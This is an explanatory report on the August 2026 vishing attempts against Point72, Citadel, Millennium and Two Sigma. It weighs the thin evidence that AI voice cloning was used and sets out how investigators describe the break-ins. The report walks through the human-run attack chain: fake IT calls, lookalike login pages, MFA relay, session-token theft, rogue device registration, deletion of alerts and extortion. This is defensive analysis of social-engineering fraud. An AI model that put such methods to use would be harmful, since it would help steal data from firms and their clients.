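# The August 2026 voice-phishing attacks on Wall Street hedge funds and the evidence for AI voice cloning

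## What happened, and the terms needed to follow it

In the summer of 2026, callers telephoned employees of some of the largest investment firms in the United States and tried to talk them into giving up access to company systems. Parmar, Burton and Natarajan (2026) reported the attempts for Bloomberg on 5 August, in *Major hedge funds targeted in wave of attempted cyberattacks*, and named the hedge funds Point72, Citadel, Millennium and Two Sigma among the targets. The attackers also tried several private equity firms, which the reporters did not name. A day later, Google described a wider campaign in which criminals used logins obtained over the phone to copy confidential files, then demanded money not to publish them.

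Some journalists, including Cohen (2026) in *Point72, Citadel among hedge funds hit by AI vishing attacks*, say that the attackers used AI to clone voices. In *Welcome to BlackFile*, an account of the wider campaign from May, Google investigators Larsen, McLellan and colleagues (2026) instead describe hired callers who pose as the targeted company's IT staff.

### The terms, in one phone call

An analyst at a hedge fund might get a call on a personal mobile on a weekday afternoon. The screen shows the firm's support line, because callers can fake the number a phone displays. A friendly stranger says that IT is moving all staff to a new kind of login and the analyst has to finish the change today.

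The analyst is invented, but the call is typical. Larsen and colleagues found callers citing a compulsory change of login method, and ringing personal mobiles to keep the victim away from the firm's security tools and its normal support channels. The faked support number appears in Okta's *Phishing kits adapt to the script of callers* (2026), along with the homework that attackers do first: they learn employees' names, the applications those employees use and the numbers that IT support calls from. (Okta sells login software to companies, and its customers are among the targets.)

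The caller is using social engineering, which means getting access or money by deceiving a person rather than by breaking software. Google's investigators say the attackers in the wider campaign did not get in through a flaw in any vendor's product. Vishing, short for voice phishing, is social engineering by telephone, with or without AI. A voice clone is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular real person. The two are easy to confuse. Vishing does not usually involve mimicking a voice, but the Bloomberg story explained it as criminals using "technology to mimic voices".

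Next the caller asks the analyst to open a web page that imitates the fund's single sign-on (SSO) page. SSO lets an employee open many work applications with one company login. The fake page is on a lookalike domain, a web address that the attackers registered to resemble the company's own login or support page. The address begins with the fund's name and contains a word such as "passkey" or "enrollment". A firm can guard one strong SSO login better than thirty weak ones, but one mistake can give an attacker access to many applications. Larsen and colleagues followed attackers from a single login into file stores such as SharePoint and OneDrive, and on to customer records in Salesforce and Zendesk.

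The analyst types a password into the fake page. At a large firm, a password alone should not be enough to log in, because the firm also requires multi-factor authentication (MFA), a second proof such as a code or an approval on a phone. MFA works well against a thief who has bought a list of old passwords, but much less well against one who is on the phone with the victim and can ask for the code. The fake page sends whatever the analyst types to the real site immediately, so the code still works when it arrives. Security firms call this kind of relay attack "adversary-in-the-middle".

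Once the real site accepts the login, it issues a session token, a piece of data that the browser stores and sends with every later request so that the user doesn't have to log in again. The site treats whoever holds the token as the analyst. Stanciuc (2026), in *Hackers hit Wall Street's biggest names with a phone-call scam*, calls these tokens "the real prize" because a thief who has one needs neither the password nor the phone. Google's investigators saw attackers reuse captured tokens to pull documents directly from victims' file stores.

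The new login that the caller promised the analyst was a passkey, a credential tied by cryptography to the genuine site's address so that a lookalike site cannot use it. When the analyst sets one up, the phone or laptop creates two matching keys, keeps the private key and gives the public key to the site. At each login the site sends a random challenge, the device signs it with the private key, and the site checks the signature with the public key. The browser allows this only at the address where the analyst created the passkey, so it finds no matching passkey on the fake page, and the analyst has no code to read out. A fund that had actually moved to passkeys and switched off its older login methods would have blocked this route.

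### Posing as a role and posing as a person

Fraudsters were making calls like this one decades ago, posing as the bank, the tax office or the police long before anyone could synthesise a passable voice. InvestmentNews' *How AI is enabling voice-based hacking attacks to become riskier* (2026) notes that hackers have long used the telephone because it works. One wave began around 2022. The Japan Times (2023) described native English speakers who rang company help desks and posed as employees who had lost their login details, with enough personal information to sound convincing. They then searched for the company's most sensitive data and used it for extortion.

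That is the 2026 scheme with the roles reversed. The caller posed as the employee, and the victim worked at the help desk. The caller needed only fluent English and good research. *Hackers Are Calling* (2026), which the law firm Goodwin wrote about this summer's campaign, states that vishing "requires no technical sophistication". That is true of the call, but the relay pages do take some technical skill.

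The analyst's caller posed as the help desk. The analyst has probably never spoken to most of the people in IT, and so has no remembered voice to compare with the caller's. The caller has to convince the analyst with the number on the screen, jargon, knowledge of the firm and the look of the login page. If the caller instead claimed to be the portfolio manager two desks away, whom the analyst hears every day, a stranger's voice would end the attempt within a sentence or two. An attacker therefore needs a voice clone, rather than a hired caller, only when the victim knows the voice of the person being impersonated.

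The published accounts differ on this point. Ropes & Gray's *Don't Take the Bait*, a law firm's note on attacks against hedge funds and asset managers, describes attackers using "synthetic voice replicas of senior executives". Larsen and colleagues describe IT impersonation throughout. *Google стверджує, що хакери телефонують фінансистам заради зламу телефона і шантажу* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of Google's August findings, describes callers posing as colleagues or IT support. That wording could fit either reading, because in a firm with thousands of employees a colleague from another floor is as unfamiliar as a technician.

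The distinction isn't always clear. In a fund with a dozen staff, everybody knows the one person who fixes the laptops, so a caller posing as IT might well need that person's voice. But the callers of 2022 could claim to be particular employees without sounding like them, as long as the help-desk worker who answered had never heard those employees speak.

An attacker might also use a generic synthetic voice, one that doesn't copy a real person, to place many calls at once or to hide an accent. Such a call would involve AI but not voice cloning. The phrase "AI vishing" covers both generic and cloned voices, so it helps to check which one each account's evidence supports.

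The analyst can easily check for either kind of impersonation by hanging up and calling the person the caller claimed to be, on a number already known to be genuine. Security teams call this callback verification.

### What the firms hold, and why a threat to publish it works

The targeted firms together manage hundreds of billions of dollars and keep highly sensitive trading and client data, according to *Vishing* (Alvarez, Jehl and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's note to its clients. Why the data is sensitive depends on the firm's business.

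A hedge fund trades in financial markets, often with borrowed money. Its most sensitive information is its positions, meaning what it owns, what it has bet against and how large those bets are. A rival who learns that a fund must soon sell a big holding can sell first and buy back at a lower price. A private equity firm buys whole companies, and its files describe planned deals, including the highest price it would pay. A seller who learns that figure can hold out for it. If news of a bid for a listed company leaks, the share price jumps and the deal may fall through. Both kinds of firm also hold records on their investors and staff, including addresses, bank details and tax numbers.

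Google's analysts say the group attacked manufacturers, real estate firms, hospitals and insurers in bulk earlier in the year, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In June and July it turned to private equity, law and financial services, where documents on pending mergers and litigation files give an extortionist more leverage. Insurance Business' *Alternative asset manager confirms hackers stole personal data in social engineering attack* (2026) adds that these firms are also attractive targets because many hold huge amounts of personal and financial data but have smaller security teams than banks of a similar size.

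Older ransomware encrypts a victim's files and sells the key. A company with good backups can restore its files and ignore the demand, but backups don't stop attackers from publishing stolen data. The attackers in Google's cases seem to have understood which files would be damaging to publish. In several break-ins they typed "confidential" and "SSN" (Social Security number) into the victim's own search tool. The sample ransom note that Larsen and colleagues reproduce gives the company 72 hours, lets it pick up to three stolen files as proof, and threatens to publish the data and contact every company the victim works with. For a business that depends on clients entrusting it with their money, contacting those clients could do as much damage as the leak.

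Legal duties make a leak still more damaging to a firm. Goodwin's lawyers list a federal rule that gives investment firms at most 30 days to notify individuals whose sensitive information an intruder has probably seen, and a New York rule that gives firms 72 hours to tell the state's financial regulator about a reportable incident. A firm that has lost Social Security numbers must tell the people affected even if it pays a ransom. But it doesn't have to reveal its positions or bid prices in these notices, so the criminals' silence about those is still worth something to the firm, as long as it trusts them to keep quiet.

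### Four questions to keep apart

A recording of the calls could settle whether the callers cloned voices. Weaker evidence could include an employee's testimony that the caller sounded like someone they knew, or cloning tools found among the attackers' software. A news story that uses "vishing" and "voice cloning" as synonyms is little evidence either way.

"Hit" and "targeted" don't specify whether attackers got in. Either word can describe a firm where an employee hung up, one where an employee typed a password into the fake page but an alert stopped the login, one where attackers got in and found little, or one where they took a million files. Two Sigma said it had no indication of any impact on its data or systems, and Point72 told investors that early signs pointed to no theft of client information. On 7 August, Stanciuc wrote that nobody had confirmed a breach, and partly credited the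 finance industry's heavy spending on security. That was out of date two weeks later. Kapko (2026), in *Apollo discloses data breach from ongoing wave of attacks hitting financial sector*, reported that the private equity firm Apollo had confirmed that attackers were inside some of its cloud platforms from 6 to 10 July and compromised personal data. Apollo's disclosure does not show what happened at the four hedge funds.

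Google tracks the group behind the wider campaign as UNC6671. "UNC" is its prefix for a cluster of activity that it has not yet matched to an established group. The group demands payment under a series of extortion brands, first BlackFile and, since May, Redact, Pink, Helix and Falcon. *Google links UNC6671 to cloud extortion brand shift* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Google attributes all of these brands to one actor or to closely connected operators, so the number of people involved is uncertain. A fake IT call to a hedge fund is not enough to identify UNC6671, because other criminals were phoning the same kinds of firm. *Seeking Counsel* (Reams, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate group, UNC3753, that used vishing against dozens of American legal, financial and professional firms between January and May.

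The last question is how the attackers reached so many firms at once. AI may have helped. Vinod Paul, whose company runs IT and security for hedge funds, told Bloomberg that attackers who could once go after 50 organisations in a targeted attack can now go after 1,000. The attackers may also have relied on hired labour and rented tools. Google's investigators say that the group pays its callers, and Okta found criminals selling ready-made phishing kits and telephone skills as services. Even if AI did help the attackers reach more firms, they need not have cloned voices, because they could have used it to research employees and build fake pages quickly while people made every call. A flawless clone of one executive's voice would also not explain how the same campaign reached dozens of companies in two months.

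## What the press and the firms said

Almost all the published information about the calls to the four hedge funds comes from a few anonymous sources who spoke to reporters in the first week of August. Two Sigma was the only one of the four to make a public statement. Later articles added many details, especially about cloned voices, but most cite no source beyond the first reports.

### The first reports and their sources

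Parmar and colleagues relied on "people familiar with the matter", who wanted anonymity because the information was not public. The reporters did not say whether these people worked at the funds, invested in them or sold them services. This matters because an investor in Point72 could have read the firm's notice about the attack without knowing anything about what the callers said. One of the people described the notice, in which Point72 told its investors on Wednesday 5 August that hackers had attacked it, that it had no early sign of stolen client information and that it was still reviewing the incident. The reporters did not quote the notice, so its wording is unknown.

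The people also told Bloomberg that hackers had tried to get into Two Sigma, Citadel and several private equity firms. The reporters added Millennium in an update. Another newspaper also cited anonymous sources. According to OODA Loop's *Big US hedge funds targeted by wave of cyber attacks*, a summary of that newspaper's story, several people described "audio phishing" at Point72 and Citadel, but only one person reported cyberattacks on Millennium, without specifying phone calls.

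Two Sigma, which manages $75 billion, told Bloomberg that it had thwarted an attempt to reach sensitive data. Its spokesperson said the security team had "responded quickly to an attempted vishing campaign" against Two Sigma and other investment managers. The spokesperson did not mention AI or a cloned voice, or say who the callers claimed to be. Spokespeople for Point72, Citadel and Millennium declined to comment.

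A separate person told Bloomberg that the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) had been in touch with its member firms about recent attempted breaches. FINRA declined to comment. Its members are broker-dealers, which buy and sell securities for customers, while hedge funds mostly have a different regulator. FINRA's contact with its members suggests that the industry took the attempts seriously, but it does not show what happened inside any of the four funds.

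Reuters published a story the same day. *Major Wall Street firms targeted in attempted cyberattacks, sources say* (Biswas, Satter and Sen) cites two anonymous people who described phone calls in which criminals tried to trick employees into granting access or handing over sensitive information. One of them also described Point72's notice, in nearly the same terms as Bloomberg's source. The two news agencies may have talked to the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent reports would be.

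Reuters presented the calls as an old method that still works. It noted that Scattered Spider, a loose-knit group of young hackers, had used the method successfully against many companies, and that security experts regard attempts to break into large financial institutions as routine. It mentioned AI only at the end, in a paragraph about cyberattacks on companies worldwide. The quotations from its two sources did not mention imitated voices.

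On 6 August, Google published a list of web addresses that the attackers had used, which let Reuters check for targets without relying on anonymous sources. Paganini (2026) reports in *Hackers Impersonate IT Support to Breach Leading Financial Companies* that Reuters found lookalike pages for more than 200 companies, including Blackstone, Bridgewater, Apollo, Bain Capital, KKR, TPG, the exchange operator CME and the ratings agency Moody's. In these cases too, the callers posed as IT staff.

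A lookalike page built for a company is good evidence that attackers prepared to call its staff, but it doesn't show that anyone answered or typed in a password. Google said the attackers had probably used all the sites on its list in attempted intrusions and that not all of the attempts had succeeded, but it named no victims. Reuters could not establish which attempts had worked. Most of the companies declined to comment or did not reply. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, said it had suffered no data breach and credited its security protocols.

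In Paganini's account of the Reuters findings, the evidence that Point72, Two Sigma and Citadel were targeted was still the investor notice and the anonymous sources, and the lookalike pages he lists imitate other companies. Stanciuc nevertheless listed the hedge funds with Blackstone and KKR as targets of one campaign by UNC6671. That is a reasonable guess, since the calls came in the same weeks and the targets were similar. But neither Two Sigma nor Point72 has publicly named its attackers, and Google did not name the group's targets.

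### Where the voice-clone claim came from

The voice-cloning claim starts with one sentence in the Bloomberg story. Parmar and colleagues wrote that the attack "featured" vishing, which they defined as a crime in which criminals "use technology to mimic voices", and attributed the whole sentence to "the people".

The sentence can be read in two ways. The sources may have told the reporters that these callers imitated voices, or they may have said only that the attack was vishing, and the reporters added an explanation of the word. The second reading fits the tenses better, because the past tense "featured" describes this attack, while the present tense "use" describes what criminals do in general. As a general explanation it is wrong, since most vishing doesn't involve imitating a voice, but reporters do sometimes get technical terms wrong. The first reading is still possible because of the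 attribution at the end. Even on that reading, the sentence includes nothing about AI or whose voices the callers imitated.

The references to AI came from two outside experts. Will Wilson, who runs a company that finds software flaws, said that AI had made it possible to carry out attacks at scale. Vinod Paul of Align, an IT company for hedge funds, said that hackers "can also listen into a phone call" and mimic the speakers' voice, tone and phrasing. Paul was describing what hackers can do, and in the remarks Bloomberg printed, he did not say that he had investigated the August calls or that anyone had eavesdropped on the four funds.

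Cohen presented Bloomberg's sentence as a finding on the day it appeared. Cohen's InvestmentNews article opens by saying that hackers "used AI voice cloning" against Point72, Citadel, Millennium and others, and cites only Bloomberg for what happened. It later defines vishing as attacks that use technology to clone or mimic voices. Readers who accept that definition will take Two Sigma's statement, which Cohen also quotes, as confirmation that the fund had faced voice clones. A day later, InvestmentNews described the attacks simply as deceptive phone calls and mentioned cloning as something AI makes possible.

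Paul's remark about eavesdropping changed in a similar way, as two articles published within five hours of each other on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn show. Early on 6 August, 鲍 reported it correctly in *黑客瞄准华尔街顶级对冲基金发动新一轮网络攻击* as a statement of what hackers can do. Later that morning, 赵 wrote in *黑客浪潮袭击华尔街* that the attackers had used AI tools to imitate the voice, tone and phrasing of people speaking on calls. Paul's original remark, including the word "can", appears in the next paragraph of 赵's article.

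By 7 August, news reports included the eavesdropping. *AI电诈入侵华尔街，2000亿规模对冲基金遇袭！*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), says the hackers listened in on phone calls to copy the speakers' voices. It adds that Point72, Citadel and Millennium had themselves disclosed an intrusion by "AI voice cloning". But Citadel and Millennium had declined to comment, and Point72's notice, as Bloomberg's and Reuters' sources described it, did not mention voices.

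Articles in English added claims about whose voices the callers had supposedly copied. Sunil (2026), in *Wall Street under cyber siege as major financial firms face attacks*, defined vishing as the use of AI to mimic the "exact voices, tones, and phrasing" of executives or colleagues. The words "tones" and "phrasing" come from Paul, but neither Paul nor Bloomberg's other sources had mentioned executives. Frank on Fraud's *AI Voice Clone Cyberattacks Hit Major Investment Firms* goes further, describing employees who answer the phone and think they are talking to their boss. Its only source for the attack is the Bloomberg story.

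Some articles contain both the claim that the attackers used AI and a reason to doubt it. Hannasdotter (2026), *Attack mot Wall Streets största fonder*, has a headline about cloned voices asking for codes and opens with a caller who sounds like a colleague, but a short analysis at the end states that nobody has said which technique the attackers used. Cyber Daily's *Wall Street firms targeted in attempted AI-powered vishing attacks* (2026) summarises what two sources told Reuters, but those sources described ordinary deceptive calls, not the "AI-powered" attacks in the headline.

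OECD's *AI Voice-Cloning Attacks Target Major Wall Street Firms* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, presents both the voice cloning and the impersonation of executives as fact. It classifies the case as an AI incident on the grounds that AI was "pivotal" to the impersonation. An AI system wrote the summary, and the page warns readers not to take it for the OECD's official view. The entry relies on press articles that repeat a single ambiguous sentence, but anyone who counts AI-enabled attacks from such a database will include this one.

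Some of those who repeated the claim also promoted security products. Frank on Fraud thanks the founder of Trusona, a security company, for the tip and recommends the company's product against such attacks. Colman, who runs the deepfake detection company Reality Defender, writes in *Wall Street's Phone Calls Prove a Voice is No Longer Proof* that the attackers reportedly posed as colleagues whom the employees knew, and he invites readers to book a demonstration of his company's software. He concedes that the software does not cover calls to personal mobiles, which the callers in Google's cases usually rang. A commercial interest doesn't make the claim false, but neither writer cites anyone who heard a call.

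### Evidence from closer to the calls

One published detail comes from someone who apparently knew what a caller had said. According to 钛媒体's *华尔街大型对冲基金遭遇网络攻击，Point 72和城堡被盯上*, a Chinese news flash of 6 August, a person familiar with the matter said that criminals had posed as one hedge fund's support staff and tried to get employees' credentials for their authenticator apps. Hannasdotter, citing the Norwegian newspaper Dagens Næringsliv, similarly reports that in at least one case the caller claimed to be the firm's IT support and asked for approval codes. Both reports may come from the same anonymous person, so they should count as one piece of evidence.

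That call closely resembles the ones in the wider campaign, and a caller posing as IT support does not need to sound like anyone in particular. Frank on Fraud calls an earlier campaign against law firms "different" because its callers had posed as IT support, but the August callers seem to have done the same with at least one hedge fund.

This doesn't rule out cloning at another fund, since attackers can try different stories on different firms. The law firm Ropes & Gray describes a different story, in which attackers used synthetic copies of senior executives' voices, together with relay pages, against "a number of prominent hedge funds and asset managers" in recent months. The firm does not cite Bloomberg, and because it has clients in the industry, it could know things that no reporter has heard.

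That makes the note the best evidence for cloning, but it is hard to use. The lawyers name no fund, give no dates, and do not say who heard the voices or how anyone established that software had produced them. Their general description of vishing includes callers who pose as an IT engineer or a compliance officer, as well as the chief financial officer. The phrase "in recent months" could include the August calls or refer only to earlier ones.

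No targeted fund, official or named investigator has said publicly that anyone heard a cloned voice on the August calls. This is only weak evidence against the use of voice cloning, because three of the four funds have said nothing in public about the calls. If a caller had successfully imitated a known executive, the fund would probably have found out quickly, since the real executive would have denied making the call, but the fund would have had little reason to tell the press.

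### How close the callers came

Bloomberg's and Reuters' sources described attempts but did not say how far any of them got. The firms' statements are consistent with quite different accounts of what happened.

Two Sigma's denial is the broadest of the funds' because it covers both data and systems. It is consistent with every employee having hung up in the first minute, or with one having typed a password into a fake page and the security team having blocked the login. The claim that the team "responded quickly" suggests there was something to respond to, but that may have been only an employee's report of an odd call.

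Point72's assurance is narrower. The sources described an early finding about client information, which did not cover the fund's trading positions, research or staff records, or whether an employee had given up a login. Some later writers overstated the finding. Cyber Daily reported that Point72 "could confirm" that no customer data had left the firm, although the review was still going on. Stanciuc wrote that Point72 and Two Sigma had detected no signs of data theft, without limiting the claim to client information.

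Citadel and Millennium declined to comment to Bloomberg. Colman concluded that none of the funds appears to have lost data, but for these two firms that conclusion rests on their refusal to comment.

Ropes & Gray is again the only source that suggests a near miss. Its lawyers write that, according to several firms, the attacks "initially fooled experienced operations staff". They do not say whether those staff gave up passwords or only talked briefly with the caller before becoming suspicious, and they do not connect the remark to the August calls. Nobody has published an account of an employee at any of the four funds entering a password, or of an alert stopping an intruder at the last moment. No source supports the claim that the attackers nearly got into these funds, and there is also no evidence that the funds stopped them easily.

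### Why firms say little, and why early denials are provisional

A hedge fund's investors can withdraw their money, so the fund has good reason to speak to them first and choose its words carefully. Publishing details of a failed call could also help the next caller make the story more convincing. If a breach led to a lawsuit, lawyers could use an early statement that turned out to be wrong. Cohen mentions that the wealth manager Mercer has faced class action litigation over a separate breach.

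Extortion gives companies another reason to stay silent. Paganini notes that some companies in the wider campaign paid ransoms and that nobody is saying which. Announcing a theft would defeat the purpose of paying to keep it quiet, and a company that is still negotiating may not want to provoke the people who hold its files. A refusal to comment is therefore as consistent with a serious breach as with a failed call and a press office that never discusses security.

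Firms that do speak early may not yet know what happened. An intruder who logs in with an employee's credentials at first looks like the employee. Google found that the attackers also deleted security alerts and password-reset notices from the accounts they took over. According to Goodwin, they used a stolen mailbox to reset passwords for applications outside the SSO and then deleted the confirmation messages. An employee who checks the inbox after a strange call may therefore find nothing wrong. To rule out a theft, investigators have to check the access records of each application the account could open, and a large firm may have dozens.

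Apollo's case suggests how long this can take. The firm made its disclosure about six weeks after the attackers left its cloud platforms, and about two weeks after Reuters found a lookalike page for the firm. Two Sigma and Point72 gave their assurances within days of the calls, and both allowed for later findings. Two Sigma said it had "no indication" of any impact, and Point72 cited only "initial indications".

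Formal breach notices are better evidence than early press statements because firms send them after an investigation and are legally required to do so. But they would still leave some questions about the four funds unanswered, because federal law would not require a fund to notify individuals if only trading positions were stolen.

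## How the break-ins worked, from investigations of victims

Many companies that won't discuss a break-in with reporters hire outside investigators, who can publish how the attackers worked without naming the client. Mandiant, the part of Google that does this work, has helped more than two dozen organisations that UNC6671 broke into since January, according to CyberScoop's *Details emerge on BlackFile's recent attacks on financial companies*. Google has published two reports on the group's methods. Larsen and colleagues wrote the first, dated 15 May. The second, *UNC6671 Rebrands*, came out on 6 August, a day after the news about the hedge funds.

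Such cases are good evidence of how the successful break-ins worked. They are much less informative about failed calls, because a firm whose employee hung up has little reason to hire an investigator. They also can't be used to calculate a success rate. Reuters found lookalike pages for more than 200 companies, but over about five weeks of the summer, while Mandiant's two dozen clients go back to January. Other victims may have hired a different firm or nobody. Google named none of the victims, so it is not known whether any of the four hedge funds was among them.

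Google's account of a break-in is strongest from the moment the employee opens the fake page, because login records, file-access logs and ransom emails stay on company systems, where investigators can read them. The phone call goes to the employee's own mobile, and the employer normally has no recording of it. Investigators presumably learn what the caller said by asking the employee, who may be embarrassed and may not remember it well.

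A second team of investigators, Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes much the same method. The team has responded to numerous data thefts since February. In RH-ISAC's *Extortion in the Enterprise*, written for a network of retail and hospitality companies, Unit 42 attributes some of these thefts, with moderate confidence, to a group that overlaps with UNC6671. GuidePoint Security's *Bird Watching* also matches Google's account, but it is less independent because its analysts combined their own findings with Google's and Okta's.

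### The call and the fake page

The help-desk caller's story about an urgent passkey or MFA update gives the employee a reason to open an unfamiliar login page. Larsen and colleagues point out that it also explains away any security alert that appears during the attack. A new-login alert would normally worry the employee, but someone who believes IT is changing the login settings expects to see one. The story is probably most convincing at a firm that is moving to passkeys and has told its staff.

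By August the callers were sometimes faking the help desk's number, which SecurityWeek's *Vishing Extortion Group UNC6671 Rebrands After Making Millions* lists among the group's new techniques. An employee who follows the common advice to check the number will then trust the call more. Callback verification still works, because faking the number on an incoming call does not redirect the employee's call to the real help desk.

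The attackers reuse one general web address for many fake login pages, putting each target company's name in front of it. They often start using a new address within minutes of registering it, according to Larsen and colleagues. A list of known malicious addresses is therefore likely to be out of date by the time the attackers call. Google warned that its list was more useful as a record of the group's habits than for blocking attacks as they happen.

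### How the victim logs the attacker in

While the employee is on the phone, an attacker has the company's real login page open. Larsen and colleagues describe a relay attack that works like this:

1. The employee types a username and password into the fake page.
2. The attacker receives them immediately and enters them on the real page.
3. The real site accepts the password and asks for a second proof. Depending on the company's settings, it sends an approval request to the employee's phone, texts a code, or asks for the code that an authenticator app is showing.
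4. The employee, who thinks this is part of the setup, approves the request or hands over the code.
5. The real site completes the login and issues a session token to the attacker's browser.

Ordinary MFA doesn't stop this because the password is correct, the code is fresh, and any approval comes from the employee's phone. The approval confirms that the employee agreed to a login, but not whose browser is being logged in.

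Some companies have strengthened MFA with number matching, in which the login page shows a number that the employee has to confirm on their phone. This works well against attackers who send approval requests at random, hoping a tired employee will tap "yes". But in a relay attack, the attacker can see the number on the real page and pass it to the employee. *modus operandi unc6671* (cyberwarrior76, 2026), an independent newsletter analysis of Google's findings, describes fake pages that ask the employee to approve the number displayed.

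Larsen and colleagues found that the attackers consistently connected through commercial VPNs, which hide a user's location, or through rented servers. A company could treat a login from either as suspicious even when the password and code are right, although a travelling employee may also use a VPN.

### Keeping access and copying the files

A session token eventually expires, and the employee won't be on the phone to help with the next login. The attacker therefore immediately registers another phone or device for MFA in the account's security settings, and can then supply the second proof alone. Larsen and colleagues say this happens so fast that the attackers have lasting access before the victim or the company's security team can spot the problem. If the company later changes the employee's password but overlooks the extra device, that device still works as the attacker's second factor.

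Mandiant described this step in January, before Google published either report on UNC6671. Mandiant's *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026) warned that callers were stealing SSO logins and adding their own devices to victims' accounts in thefts carried out under the name ShinyHunters. Google considers that operation independent of UNC6671, although UNC6671 used the ShinyHunters name at least once to make a threat more credible. Investigators therefore can't identify who is behind a break-in from the method alone.

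The attackers first look around the victim's file stores in a browser and then switch to scripts, small programs that fetch files one after another. Investigators could tell because the access logs recorded the programming tools that had requested the files. In one case a script went through more than a million files in SharePoint and OneDrive, which would take a person opening one file a second more than eleven days. Programmers have written scripts like this for decades, and nothing in Google's description of the copying requires AI.

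Using the stolen mailbox to reset other passwords was new in Google's August report, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Links Redact Extortion Group to BlackFile Rebrand*. The messages the attackers delete afterwards include notices of MFA changes, according to cyberwarrior76, so the employee may not learn of the extra device either.

This makes it harder to remove the attackers. A security team may lock the SSO account, cancel its sessions, delete the extra MFA device and conclude that the attack is over. But the attackers may still have working passwords for applications outside the SSO, and they have deleted the emails that would have shown which ones. The newsletter recommends that companies list these applications in advance, which seems sensible even for firms this group never calls.

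### The ransom demand and the pressure to pay

The first ransom notes came from personal email accounts with randomly generated names, so spam filters could catch them and employees could easily ignore them. Since at least March, the attackers have also sent messages from hijacked company email and Microsoft Teams accounts, so a demand can appear to come from a colleague. Unit 42 saw the same practice in attacks under the Pink brand, according to TechNadu's *Pink Extortion Group Linked to UNC6671 and The Com Uses Vishing*.

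Larsen and colleagues found that some early victims had only 24 or 48 hours to respond, and that 72 hours became the standard deadline in late January. The early notes did not name the group but directed victims to an encrypted messaging service, where the attackers introduced themselves as BlackFile.

Google published a sample first note in which the attackers claim to have taken data including contracts, personnel files, executives' emails, customer records and the staff directory, which contains employees' names, job titles and mobile numbers. Larsen and colleagues do not say how the attackers chose the people they later harassed, but they could have learned from a stolen directory who runs the company and how to reach those people.

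If the company does not answer, the attackers send a second note giving it another 72 hours. In Google's sample, they threaten to contact journalists and to write to people whose addresses appear in the stolen emails. They also tell the company to ignore any data recovery firm that advises against negotiating. They usually demand millions of dollars at first but often accept much less from a company that negotiates.

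The attackers may escalate if a victim doesn't respond. During one incident, they used dozens of Gmail accounts to flood employees' mailboxes until automatic limits stopped them. In other cases they left threatening voicemails for senior executives. In severe cases they turned to swatting, which means reporting a fake violent emergency at someone's address to send armed police there. This may make an executive want to pay regardless of what the stolen files contain. CyberScoop reports that some recent victims were also swatted, and that several groups within The Com, a loose network of cybercriminals, use the tactic.

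Besides holding sensitive data, financial firms often carry insurance against cyberattacks. Austin Larsen, who co-wrote the May report, told Cybersecurity Dive that this makes them seem more likely to pay.

The attackers did not always carry out their threats. By mid-May, Google had seen BlackFile publish only file samples and lists of folders on its leak site, never a victim's complete data, and the group did not advertise the site. This may offer only limited reassurance to a company deciding whether to pay, because Google's observation covers a few months and one extortion brand, and criminals can still sell or use unpublished files later.

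Similar attacks continued in November. IntelFusions' *Fake IT callers steal data from hospitals and law firms* (2026) summarises Unit 42's *Dialing for Data* (2026), a study of several groups connected to The Com, including ShinyHunters. In the typical case, the attacker had obtained the password, registered a new MFA device and started running a script within minutes of the call, and staff then learned of the theft from a Teams message. Unit 42 found that attackers sometimes returned to the same organisation weeks after a failed attempt, so a fund that fought off a call in August could not assume that it was safe from another.

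### Who made the calls and wrote the emails

Larsen and colleagues write that the calls are "typically made by 'callers' hired by the threat actor". According to CyberScoop, the group uses hundreds of them. Many are low-level recruits who work for a small fee or to earn the group's goodwill, and their job is to get the first login.

This is the most direct evidence about the voices on the phone in the wider campaign, and it suggests that most were human. The group would have less reason to recruit and pay so many callers if it had software that could hold these conversations reliably. But the May report does not explain how Google knows that the callers were hired, and "typically" allows for exceptions. A hired caller could also use software to change an accent or disguise a voice, and with no recording, investigators might never find out.

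Investigators would be more likely to notice a clone of a particular person's voice, because an employee who thought a known colleague had called would probably tell them so, and the colleague would deny making the call. Larsen and colleagues mention no such case, and cyberwarrior76 found no mention of synthetic voices in any of Google's three publications about the group.

Google's other clue about AI comes from the ransom emails. The first messages usually contain no errors, but some follow-ups do. The sample one has "proteciton" and "evidense". Larsen and colleagues take these mistakes as a sign that people wrote the follow-ups, which is reasonable, since language models rarely misspell common words unless asked to. AI could have written the error-free first messages, but so could one careful person preparing a template for every victim. Google does not claim that AI wrote them, and the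 emails are not evidence about the calls.

These findings may not apply to the hedge funds. cyberwarrior76 argues, with moderate confidence, that the attacks on the funds were separate from UNC6671's campaign or only partly overlapped with it. The main reason given is that Google describes callers posing as IT staff, while the reporting based on Bloomberg describes cloned voices of executives and colleagues. But the cloned-voice description comes from later retellings of one ambiguous sentence in Bloomberg, so the supposed difference in method is weak evidence of different attackers.

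The reported call in which criminals posed as a hedge fund's support staff would fit UNC6671 and the callers using the ShinyHunters name equally well. It is a poorer match for UNC3753, which was phoning law and financial firms in the spring, because Reams and colleagues describe that group's callers as trying to gain remote access to company systems.

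## What the attackers' own software shows

A week before the news about the hedge funds, Okta described Work Panel, a web console that criminals were using to run calls like these (Diallo, 2026, *Behind the scenes of a vishing operation*). A group uses it to prepare vishing campaigns and to direct them while its callers are on the phone. A victim's logs record what the attackers did to one company, but the console also shows how they organised their work and which jobs they left to people.

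Moussa Diallo, a researcher at Okta, writes only that the material came from "a sensitive source", and iTnews' *Okta details 'Work Panel', a turnkey SaaS platform for vishing crews* confirms that Okta revealed nothing more. Outsiders can't tell how complete the material is, or whether the console has changed since. Okta ties the console to at least one of the groups it tracks as O-UNC-045. GuidePoint Security treats that label as another name for UNC6671. Its own analysts found several Work Panel installations, the earliest from April.

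Nobody has published evidence that the people who phoned Point72, Citadel, Millennium or Two Sigma used the Work Panel console. Its developer designed it for sale to many independent groups, so a call run from it does not necessarily come from UNC6671.

Okta also has a commercial interest in the subject. The fake pages imitate its login product, among others, and Diallo recommends Okta's own phishing-resistant login as a defence. Okta might therefore blame customers' settings rather than its product. But its commercial interest gives it no obvious reason to omit a voice-cloning feature from its description of the tool, since mentioning one would have made the tool sound more alarming.

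### Callers, managers and administrators

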